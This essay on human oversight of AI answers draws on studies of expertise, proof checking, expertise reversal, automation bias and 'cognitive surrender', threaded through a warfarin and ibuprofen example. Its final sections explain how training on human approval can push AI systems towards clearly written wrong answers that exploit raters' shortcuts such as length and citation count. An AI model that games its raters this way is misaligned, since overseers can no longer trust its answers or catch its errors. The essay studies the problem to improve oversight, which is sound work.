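Experts also sort problems differently. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to group 24 mechanics problems. The undergraduates tended to put problems about springs in one group and problems about ramps in another. The doctoral students would put a spring problem with a ramp problem if the same principle, such as conservation of energy, solved both.

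The editor probably groups ibuprofen with other remedies for aches, while the pharmacist groups it with aspirin and other drugs that make bleeding more likely. The pharmacist also recognizes warfarin and ibuprofen together as a familiar danger.

Experts also know where mistakes usually occur. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem resembled a published five-dimensional calculation whose equations had to be adapted to four dimensions. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, an error that Chandra and colleagues say would have been obvious to an expert. A physicist who knew the published paper would check that step first, but other readers would have no particular reason to suspect it.

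Expertise doesn't improve every kind of memory. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) describes research in which medical students sometimes recalled specific cases better than experienced doctors. One common explanation is that doctors condense the details of a case into a diagnosis. An expert overseer might similarly remember the gist of an AI answer but forget a wrong number in it.

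### How students check proofs

Checking a mathematical proof is much like supervising an AI answer, because the reader has to accept or reject an argument someone else wrote. The argument can be faulty even when its conclusion is true.

For *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates taking an introductory course on proofs. Each student read four arguments for the true statement that if the square of a positive whole number is divisible by 3, then so is the number. Only one of the arguments proved it. Students could say they were unsure until the end of the interview, when they had to decide. Overall, 46% of their first judgments and 81% of their final ones were correct. The table shows the results for the real proof and the faulty arguments separately.

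| Argument | Students' verdict | First judgments | Final judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| the real proof | accept | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| the real proof | unsure | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| three faulty arguments | accept | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| three faulty arguments | reject | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| three faulty arguments | unsure | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Even at the end, the students accepted a quarter of the faulty arguments. Their final score was 81%, but a student who rejected all four arguments would have scored 75%. The number of false acceptances fell only from eight to six, so most of the improvement came from fewer "unsure" verdicts. The interviewer was also their teacher, and although she never said which arguments were proofs, her questions kept them thinking. Someone rereading alone would probably improve less.

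Four of the eight students at first accepted an argument that proved the wrong thing. In essence, it supposed that the number *n* was divisible by 3, so that *n* = 3*m* for some whole number *m*, and then showed that

n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²)

which means that *n*² is divisible by 3 as well. The algebra is correct, but the students needed a proof that starts from *n*² and reaches *n*. The argument is like showing that every poodle is a dog when the task is to show that every dog is a poodle. Checking the algebra line by line would never expose the mistake.

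Most of the errors students found were in details such as notation. Only two students could prove the statement themselves before reading the arguments, and only those two said that this argument proved the converse of the statement. Two people are very little evidence, but the result fits the idea that being able to produce an answer helps people check one. A person's own attempt can also mislead them. One of the two students seems to have misread a different argument because it resembled their failed first attempt.

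The students said they read slowly, went through a proof more than once and checked that each step had support. But in practice they relied heavily on whether an argument made sense to them. One student liked the backward argument and could "see it better than the rest", as research on fluency would predict.

### What mathematicians do differently

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians, and tracked their eyes as they read. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes, but the students didn't. The two groups took about equally long overall, so extra reading time doesn't explain the mathematicians' success.

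One of the mistakes was much like the ibuprofen line. A nine-line argument about prime numbers was sound except for one false statement, that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 disproves this, because it leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, compared with 55% of the students. Anyone could have found the counterexample by trying a few small numbers, but they would first have needed a reason to doubt the statement.

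The eye movements suggest how the mathematicians read.

| Measure | Students | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| share of viewing time spent on formulas | 55% | 45% |
| average total time on formulas | 370 seconds | 349 seconds |
| eye movements between lines, per argument | 53.3 | 78.8 |
| share of reading time before the first look at the last line | 66% | 50% |

The mathematicians spent about as long on formulas as the students did, but longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. They also moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly between neighboring ones. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another.

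To test this, the researchers counted how often people reading the nine-line argument looked back from one line to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for steps that needed a warrant than for steps that didn't, while students did it 5.0 more times. Six of the eight steps needed a warrant, so people who looked back more often everywhere would also show a larger difference, but probably not one three times as large. Eye movements can't show what the mathematicians were thinking, though.

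The ibuprofen line also depends on a warrant, here an unstated assumption. The page says that warfarin makes bleeding more likely and then recommends ibuprofen, which makes sense only if ibuprofen doesn't add to that risk. An editor could learn to look for such assumptions, and some exercises train readers to do so by having them explain proofs to themselves. Judging whether the assumption is true still takes a pharmacist or a reliable source.

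### The limits of expertise

Mathematicians agreed about the clear mistakes but disagreed about some of the other arguments. Five of the 12 rejected the argument that Selden and Selden consider a real proof, and the group split six to six on another. Some objected to the style, and others to mathematical problems such as unclear definitions or hidden assumptions. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some mathematicians may have seen problems that others missed, or that they may hold different standards of proof. Two experts checking a page for a charity could disagree for either reason, and the charity would need to find out which.

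Experts also can't always describe how they check. Some mathematicians told Keith Weber in interviews that they read quickly through a proof to get the big picture and then went back for the details. But the mathematicians Inglis and Alcock studied spent, on average, half their reading time before first looking at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed otherwise. So anyone writing a checklist for non-experts should watch experts at work as well as interview them.

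In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with very different views of expert intuition, agreed on when people can trust it. The environment must be regular enough for people to learn its patterns, and they need long practice with good feedback. Firefighters can develop reliable intuitions about burning buildings, but stock pickers are much less likely to develop them about share prices. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

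The pharmacist knows about ibuprofen and warfarin from research and training, but an intuition that an AI answer "looks wrong" would have to come from experience with AI answers. A programmer may find out within minutes that code doesn't work, while an editor who approves a hundred health pages may never hear about the mistakes in them. AI developers also replace their models often, and the new model may make different kinds of mistakes.

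People who consider themselves experts can also claim knowledge they don't have. In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew various financial terms, including invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about personal finance, the more likely they were to claim to know the invented terms. In another experiment, warning people that some terms weren't real did not remove this tendency. If an AI answer contained an invented term, an overseer who felt knowledgeable about the subject might be less likely than a beginner to look it up.

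Formal study can have a similar effect. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found in 2016 that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, apparently because they didn't realize how much they had forgotten. A surgeon who last studied pharmacology 20 years ago might approve the warfarin page more confidently than the editor would, without being much better at checking it.

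Experience doesn't necessarily help people notice what has influenced them, either. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices of houses and found that the prices swayed experienced real estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment. Requarth argues that spotting a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted, and doubts that expertise brings both.

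### Why extra help can hold experts back

If experts and beginners read so differently, the same AI answer may not suit both. Education researchers have found that guidance that helps novices can be useless or even harmful to people who know more, an effect they call expertise reversal.

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. Working memory is limited, and both the subject and the way a teacher or text presents it take up some of that capacity. A beginner who has to work out which part of a diagram a sentence refers to has less capacity left for learning. Explanations and worked examples reduce that burden. Experts can treat a familiar pattern as one item, as the chess master did, so they don't need the same help, and reading it takes up attention they could use for something else.

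In the late 1990s, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and Sweller tested this with trade apprentices who were learning to read electrical diagrams. As beginners, the apprentices learned more from diagrams with explanations written into them, but after more training they did better with the diagram alone. Kalyuga and other colleagues later found a similar change with worked examples. These helped apprentices more than solving problems did at first, but the advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience.

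Across experiments, more support fairly consistently helps novices and hinders learners who already know more. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge scored about 0.51 standard deviations higher with more support, while learners with more knowledge scored about 0.43 standard deviations higher with less. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with more support did better than about 69% of beginners with less, and the average knowledgeable learner with less support did better than about 67% of similar learners with more. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

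### When a less coherent text teaches more

A study by Danielle McNamara and colleagues (1996) is closer to what overseers do, because it tested reading. School students read one of four versions of a science text. The more coherent versions spelled out connections that the others left to the reader. On the warfarin page, for example, a coherent version might say:

> Warfarin slows blood clotting. Because clots form more slowly, people who take warfarin bruise more easily.

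A less coherent version might say only:

> Warfarin slows blood clotting. People may bruise more easily.

Students who knew little about the subject learned more from a coherent text. Students who knew more did better with the least coherent one, mainly on tasks that required a good situation model, such as answering questions that needed inferences. McNamara and colleagues think the gaps made these students work out the connections themselves. Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) quotes their conclusion that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say".

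Later research suggests that less coherent text helps fewer readers than it first seemed to. Among 143 college students who read texts of high or low coherence, the less coherent text helped only those who knew a lot about the subject but were weaker readers. Skilled readers who knew as much did better with the coherent text, perhaps because they already read actively and don't need gaps in the text to make them think.

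*Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* reports preliminary analyses in which prior knowledge strongly affected comprehension but coherence had no overall effect. Coherence could still have helped novices and hindered experts, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average. But the evidence is too mixed to justify deliberately giving experts poorly connected text.

### Learning from a text and finding what is wrong with it

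These experiments used accurate material and measured what people learned from it, so the results may not carry over to error detection.

For experts, gaps could even make errors harder to catch. When a proof leaves out a reason, mathematicians sometimes supply their own, which may be quite different from the author's. An expert could repair a bad argument this way without realizing it was bad. Suppose the warfarin page said that patients could restart the drug "soon" after an operation. A pharmacist might silently fill in a safe interval, but a patient wouldn't know how long to wait. If the page gave a number of days, the pharmacist could check it.

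Requarth describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer program that helps detect cancer. The six most skilled readers caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the program. Six is a small group, and if the researchers chose them for their high scores on the same images, some of the drop could be chance, because people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. A program that detects cancers also differs from a written explanation, so the result supports the general idea that help can hinder experts more than it supports any particular way of writing an answer.

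A simpler reason to give experts less explanation is that it takes less time to read. Suppose an AI system can write either a short or a full version of the warfarin page for its reviewers. The short version lists only the recommendations. The full version also gives the reason for each one, including the claim that ibuprofen doesn't affect bleeding. The table follows the same steps as the earlier calculations, again with invented numbers.

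| Reader and version | Reads the line | Notices a problem | Can settle it | Sound objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| editor, short | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| editor, full | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| pharmacist, short | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| pharmacist, full | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.54 |

The full version doubles the editor's chance of raising a sound objection, because a stated reason gives the editor something to question. It lowers the pharmacist's chance, because the pharmacist didn't need the reason and is now less likely to reach the line. But the editor gains only if the reason makes them more likely to notice the problem. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they came with explanations, so the reason could reassure the editor instead. If the editor's chance of noticing stayed at 0.1, the full version would reduce their chance of raising a sound objection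 to 0.03.

A non-expert probably needs an answer that defines its terms and states the facts behind each recommendation, so that they have something specific to look up. A specialist probably needs a short list of the claims that could do the most harm, such as doses and drug combinations, with the reasoning available on request. Researchers could test both ideas by planting the same errors in short and full versions of an answer, giving them to pharmacists and lay editors, and counting how often each group accepts wrong claims or rejects correct ones.

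An AI system would also have to identify which kind of overseer it was writing for. Atir and colleagues' findings suggest that asking people to rate their own expertise would be risky. Asking them a few questions about the subject would work better, and Learning and the Brain gives teachers similar advice. But expertise is a matter of degree, and a pharmacist who specializes in cancer drugs may need some explanations that a colleague at a warfarin clinic could skip.

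### When experts grade the best systems

By late 2026, AI systems were good enough at some specialist tasks to expose mistakes in experts' own work. The physicists who contributed problems to TheoPhysEval also supplied the solutions. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected those errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

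The original marks were false rejections, based on solutions by people who were about as well qualified as any overseer could be. A rough calculation shows why this will happen more often as systems improve. Suppose an AI system is right 98% of the time, as Astra was, and an expert's solution is right 90% of the time, an invented figure. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that they never make the same one. The system is right and the expert wrong in

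0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098

of cases. They disagree whenever at least one of them is wrong, which happens in

1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118

of cases. So when they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time (0.098 / 0.118). An expert who finds that a very reliable system has given a different answer should therefore recheck their own work as well as the system's. This doesn't apply to the warfarin page, because the interaction with ibuprofen is well established and the pharmacist is very unlikely to be wrong about it.

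Comparing an expert's answer with an AI system's doesn't reveal a mistake they both made, because the answers match and nobody has a reason to look again. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which could make shared mistakes more likely.

Expertise at this level is also very narrow. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, and say that specialists in one area often wouldn't know the terms used in another. A leading physicist checking the whole set would be a non-expert on most of it.

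TheoPhysEval graded only the final answers, which experts could reduce to numbers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that matching numbers alone don't show that an argument is valid. The students in Selden and Selden's study faced the same problem, because all four arguments reached a true conclusion but three failed to prove it.

Much professional work has no single final answer to compare with a key. In tests that Hong described in November 2026, staff at Epoch AI graded AI systems on tasks from their own work and saw a gap between leading models that had scored about equally on benchmarks. The staff knew what each piece of work was for, so they could judge things that an answer key leaves out, such as whether a report emphasized the right findings. A non-expert could check the same report's arithmetic and follow its argument, but might not know if it had left out the most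 important result.

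## How seeing the AI's answer first shapes the verdict

The pharmacist has a view on warfarin and ibuprofen before opening the page, while the editor forms one only after reading the AI system's recommendation. Anything the editor does next, including looking things up, therefore starts from that recommendation.

### Deference, automation bias and confirmation bias

An editor who thinks "the AI knows more medicine than I do" and approves the page without checking is deferring to the AI. Deference is a behavior and may or may not be a mistake.

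Automation bias and confirmation bias are faults in handling evidence. Recchia and colleagues describe automation bias as a tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. The editor would show this bias by reading a pharmacy leaflet that warns against ibuprofen and deciding that the AI must have allowed for that. Confirmation bias is a more general tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The editor would show it by searching for "ibuprofen with food joint pain", finding several pages that recommend ibuprofen to the general public, and stopping there. The editor could do the same when checking a page written by a colleague instead of an AI.

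More time for research could help an editor who would otherwise defer to the AI, but an editor with a strong confirmation bias might spend it collecting support for the wrong answer.

### When deferring is the better bet

A non-expert has good reason to defer to a system that is usually right. Suppose the system writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. A non-expert editor catches 40% of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the right ones.

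| AI answers | Editor flags | Editor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| all | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

20 / (20 + 95) ≈ 0.17

so when the editor objects, the AI is right about five times out of six. The editor's verdicts are correct on 875 answers, or 87.5%, while someone who accepted everything would be correct on 95%. Better systems make this worse. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same editor would raise 4 true alarms and 99 false ones, and fewer than 4% of the flags would be right. An editor who knew these figures could reasonably conclude that their own doubts were usually mistaken and stop raising them.

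But the charity employs an editor to catch the 50 wrong answers, and an editor who always defers catches none of them. Their approval is no evidence that an answer is right, because they would have approved a wrong one too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) raises the same worry about people who rate AI output with an AI assistant's help. If the assistant gives them a persuasive answer, they might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

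Which argument is stronger depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. By acting on the flags, the editor avoids accepting 20 wrong answers but rejects 95 right ones. That is worthwhile if publishing a wrong answer is more than 4.75 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is probably true for advice that could cause serious bleeding.

The choice is also easier if a flag leads to a second look instead of a rejection. A pharmacist who checked the 115 flagged answers would find 20 errors, compared with about 6 in 115 answers picked at random. The editor's doubts are therefore useful, even though most of them are wrong. But the pharmacist would not see the other 30 errors, which are in answers the editor accepted.

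### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested what happens when non-experts know that a system is right most of the time. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned an AI model for as long as they liked and answered again. They couldn't look anything up elsewhere. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly, and they chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly.

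Conversation with the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers.

Recchia and colleagues counted 72 cases in which a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, so they answered 72 of 192 such questions correctly, or 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they got about 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly wrong, or 18%. These rates are close to the invented ones for the editor, and here too participants lost more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

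Twenty of the 72 successes owed little to the participant, because the model supported the right answer during the conversation and didn't clearly contradict itself later. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong. If the AI system repeated its ibuprofen advice however the editor phrased the question, the consistency would probably reassure the editor.

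Before the conversation, half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. This didn't reliably improve their overall accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better than the others when that answer was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that last comparison. The probabilities they gave were less accurate on average. The researchers suggest this is because the other group trusted the model more, and the model was usually right.

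### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study spent about seven minutes on a question and had no outside source to check. In the second study, which removed both limits, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers first estimated the chance that each option was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

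Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, these included looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options, which GPT-4 interpreted as "cry" and "scream".

The guidance did not improve accuracy overall, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, people did no better on average than someone who immediately accepted every answer. Among the first 67 people, those with the guidance did slightly worse than those without it. That difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer and received slightly different instructions.

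The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. Specialists reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant concluded that the AI was correct because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, suggesting that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people surer of its conclusion.

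Some of the rise could be reasonable, though. Suppose someone knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, and that 20 minutes of research would expose 80% of its wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If they search and find no problem, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

and they should feel surer, even in the cases where the answer is in fact wrong. But if research exposes only 20% of wrong answers, the result is

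0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79

and finding nothing should hardly change their mind. The subjects were hard and the guidance was mediocre, so the second figure is probably closer to these participants' situation. Their mistake may have been to treat a weak search as a strong one. An editor who looks up ibuprofen's usual dose, finds that the page has it right, and approves the line has made the same mistake.

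The researchers also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average score was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the answer pulls people towards the AI's own accuracy, whether they are good or bad at research. But a group of ten is too small to establish that, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

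Hiding the answer may not be enough to protect an overseer's judgment. Recchia and colleagues note that people who can guess what a system would say may lean towards that answer before they start. An editor who knows that AI systems often suggest ibuprofen for aches could be swayed without reading the page.

### A more hopeful result

Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants answered 100 exam questions from many subjects, or 100 timed reading questions from QuALITY, and questioned the model however they liked. The table compares individual accuracy with the best result the researchers got from the model alone.

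| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| people alone | 57% | 49% |
| model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| people with the model | 75% | 77% |

These figures come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded whoever did best alone on each. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which let participants learn when to trust the model. Overseers rarely get such feedback, but it may not have mattered much, since accuracy improved by less than one percentage point between the first and second halves of the work.

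Participants thought it had helped to ask the model for individual facts before asking about the whole problem, and to ask about each option separately as a true-or-false question. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results: people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses among the four options on the others. Alone, they score

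0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57

which matches the participants' unaided result. When asked directly, without the techniques that raised its score to 66%, the model was also right 57% of the time. If the person defers to it on everything they don't know, and it does equally well on those questions, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which matches the result with the model. The person hasn't caught a single error by examining what the model said. This doesn't prove that participants worked this way, and the model probably did worse on the questions people found hard, but the strategy could account for the whole gain.

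The transcripts contain no sign that longer questioning was the source of participants' success. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. People presumably talk longer about questions they find difficult, so the difference doesn't mean that questioning the model did harm.

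Knowing some of the answers helps less as models become more accurate. If a model is right 98% of the time, a person who knows 43% of the answers can correct at most about 43% of its mistakes, which raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. The editor also doesn't know the one fact that matters on the warfarin page.

The reading task result is harder to explain away, because nobody knew the stories in advance and the length of the conversation had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants asked the model for quotations and searched the passage for them, so they could check its claims against text it hadn't written. Bowman and colleagues' result is therefore more encouraging for overseers who can consult a source than for those who can only question the model.

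Even then, confidence could mislead. On the exam questions, the researchers combined the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Combined answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people, AI systems and the two together across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in making decisions and to do better in creating things, such as texts. They usually beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

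Overseers usually make decisions, often about a system that knows more than they do, and combinations of people and AI did worst in those conditions. But doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone is a demanding test. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people improved from 55% to 71% with the model's help, which would still count as a failure because the model alone scored 75%. The average loss also disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, and nearly all the experiments came before today's systems.

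People can still add something to a stronger system if they judge separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check whether sentences from AI answers were accurate. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people working without the checker was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked a cut-off for "least confident" that gave one of the best results on the same data, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

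These people hadn't seen the checker's verdict. When the researchers showed other workers its verdict and reasoning, they did better than unaided workers on the difficult sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving no reliable gain. A second opinion is useful largely because the person giving it makes different mistakes, and people who have seen the first opinion are more likely to repeat its mistakes.

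### Cognitive surrender

In the experiments described so far, participants either had to read the AI's output or had the task of questioning it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) made consulting the AI optional. The study used seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as the bat-and-ball problem, and put a chat assistant beside each. Hidden instructions randomly made the assistant give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation.

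In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the assistant opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. They were also more confident overall than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

A later experiment with 450 people tested whether motivation helps. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved, including those where they never opened the assistant.

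| Experiment and group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| first experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| later experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| later experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, people who asked for advice and got a wrong answer rejected it 42% of the time, up from 20%. Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced uncritical reliance on the assistant. But they also made people better at the puzzles without an assistant. People were less accurate with a wrong assistant than with none, by about 12 percentage points without payment and feedback and about 19 with them. So the extra motivation made people more accurate but didn't clearly make wrong advice less harmful. The feedback also showed participants how often the assistant was wrong, which the editor has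 no easy way to learn.

Shaw and Nave call the behavior "cognitive surrender": a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. They consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors in using automated tools. They accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice.

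Their measure doesn't fully separate surrender from offloading. They counted following a wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and then solving the puzzle as offloading. Someone who thought hard about the assistant's explanation and found it convincing would therefore count the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Across all the experiments, 73% of the cases in which people consulted an assistant that gave a wrong answer counted as surrender.

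Many people would have made the same mistake alone, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give to these puzzles. In the first experiment, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong without an assistant and 69% wrong with one that gave wrong answers. That 15-point difference is a better guide to the harm than the 80% who followed bad advice. The ibuprofen line resembles these puzzles in one way, since the editor might well have suggested ibuprofen without the AI.

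People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. In a second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those participants did worse overall, but people who used the assistant regularly still did much better when it was right than when it was wrong.

None of these participants had a pharmacist to ask. The editor's most useful verdict on the ibuprofen line may be "I don't know", because the question can then go to someone who does. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that seeing AI advice makes people less willing to give that answer, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions the AI almost always got wrong, and they say nobody has tested whether the effect is as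 strong when the AI is usually right.

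## What changes when AI systems are trained on human approval

Developers who train an AI system on human approval adjust it towards the kinds of answers that people approved before, including some that were wrong. This can favour mistakes that reviewers tend to miss, whereas nobody chooses textbook sentences for how well they get past a reader who is looking for mistakes. The ibuprofen line may have reached the editor partly because earlier raters approved similar lines.

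### How approval can favor convincing errors

Training AI systems on human approval may make them produce more wrong answers that look right. The argument is that people who rate answers use shortcuts, such as taking length for thoroughness, and that the reward model, which predicts their preferences, learns the same shortcuts. Training then makes the system produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly.

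In an invented example, a system answers the question about an aching joint in three ways. Raters approve a correct answer 70% of the time, a muddled one recommending ibuprofen 30% of the time, and a clear one recommending ibuprofen 80% of the time. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share of the answers by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Wrong and muddled | Wrong and clear | Wrong answers accepted |
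|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 47% |
| 2 | 54% | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 10 | 34% | 0% | 66% | 80% |

Accuracy rises at first because the muddled answers disappear, then falls as clearly written wrong answers replace correct ones. If raters had approved correct answers 85% of the time, correct answers would have made up 79% of the total after ten rounds. But nearly all the remaining errors would have been clearly written ones, which raters approve 80% of the time. So training on approval can make a system more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to catch.

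Real training is more complicated, and usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### What raters reward

Good evidence links length and citations to approval, at least among the general public. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who had compared answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search. Longer answers tended to win, which fits the finding that longer explanations make people more confident. The link between length and approval was about half as strong for simple factual questions.

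People also tended to vote for answers with more citations. In about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.27 versus 0.29, where zero means no association). People may have been counting citations without opening them, but these are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

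Researchers judging scientific answers behaved differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed two sets of these judgments, with 12,249 and 169 comparisons. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of being preferred rose or fell when it had one standard deviation more of that feature than its rival.

| Feature | Larger set | Smaller set |
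|---|---|---|
| variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| citations that didn't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| length | −1.2 (not reliable) | +21.4 |

These judges could open the sources and had research training, which may be why extra citations didn't impress them. The two studies also adjusted for different things, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Even among researchers, the effect of length differed greatly between the two sets.

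Raters can also put presentation above accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved AI judges' ratings but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings.

### What reward models learn

Reward models learn shortcuts, but not always the ones people use. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers had a structured format such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

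The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). The reward models had turned slight patterns in their training data into strong preferences that people mostly didn't share.

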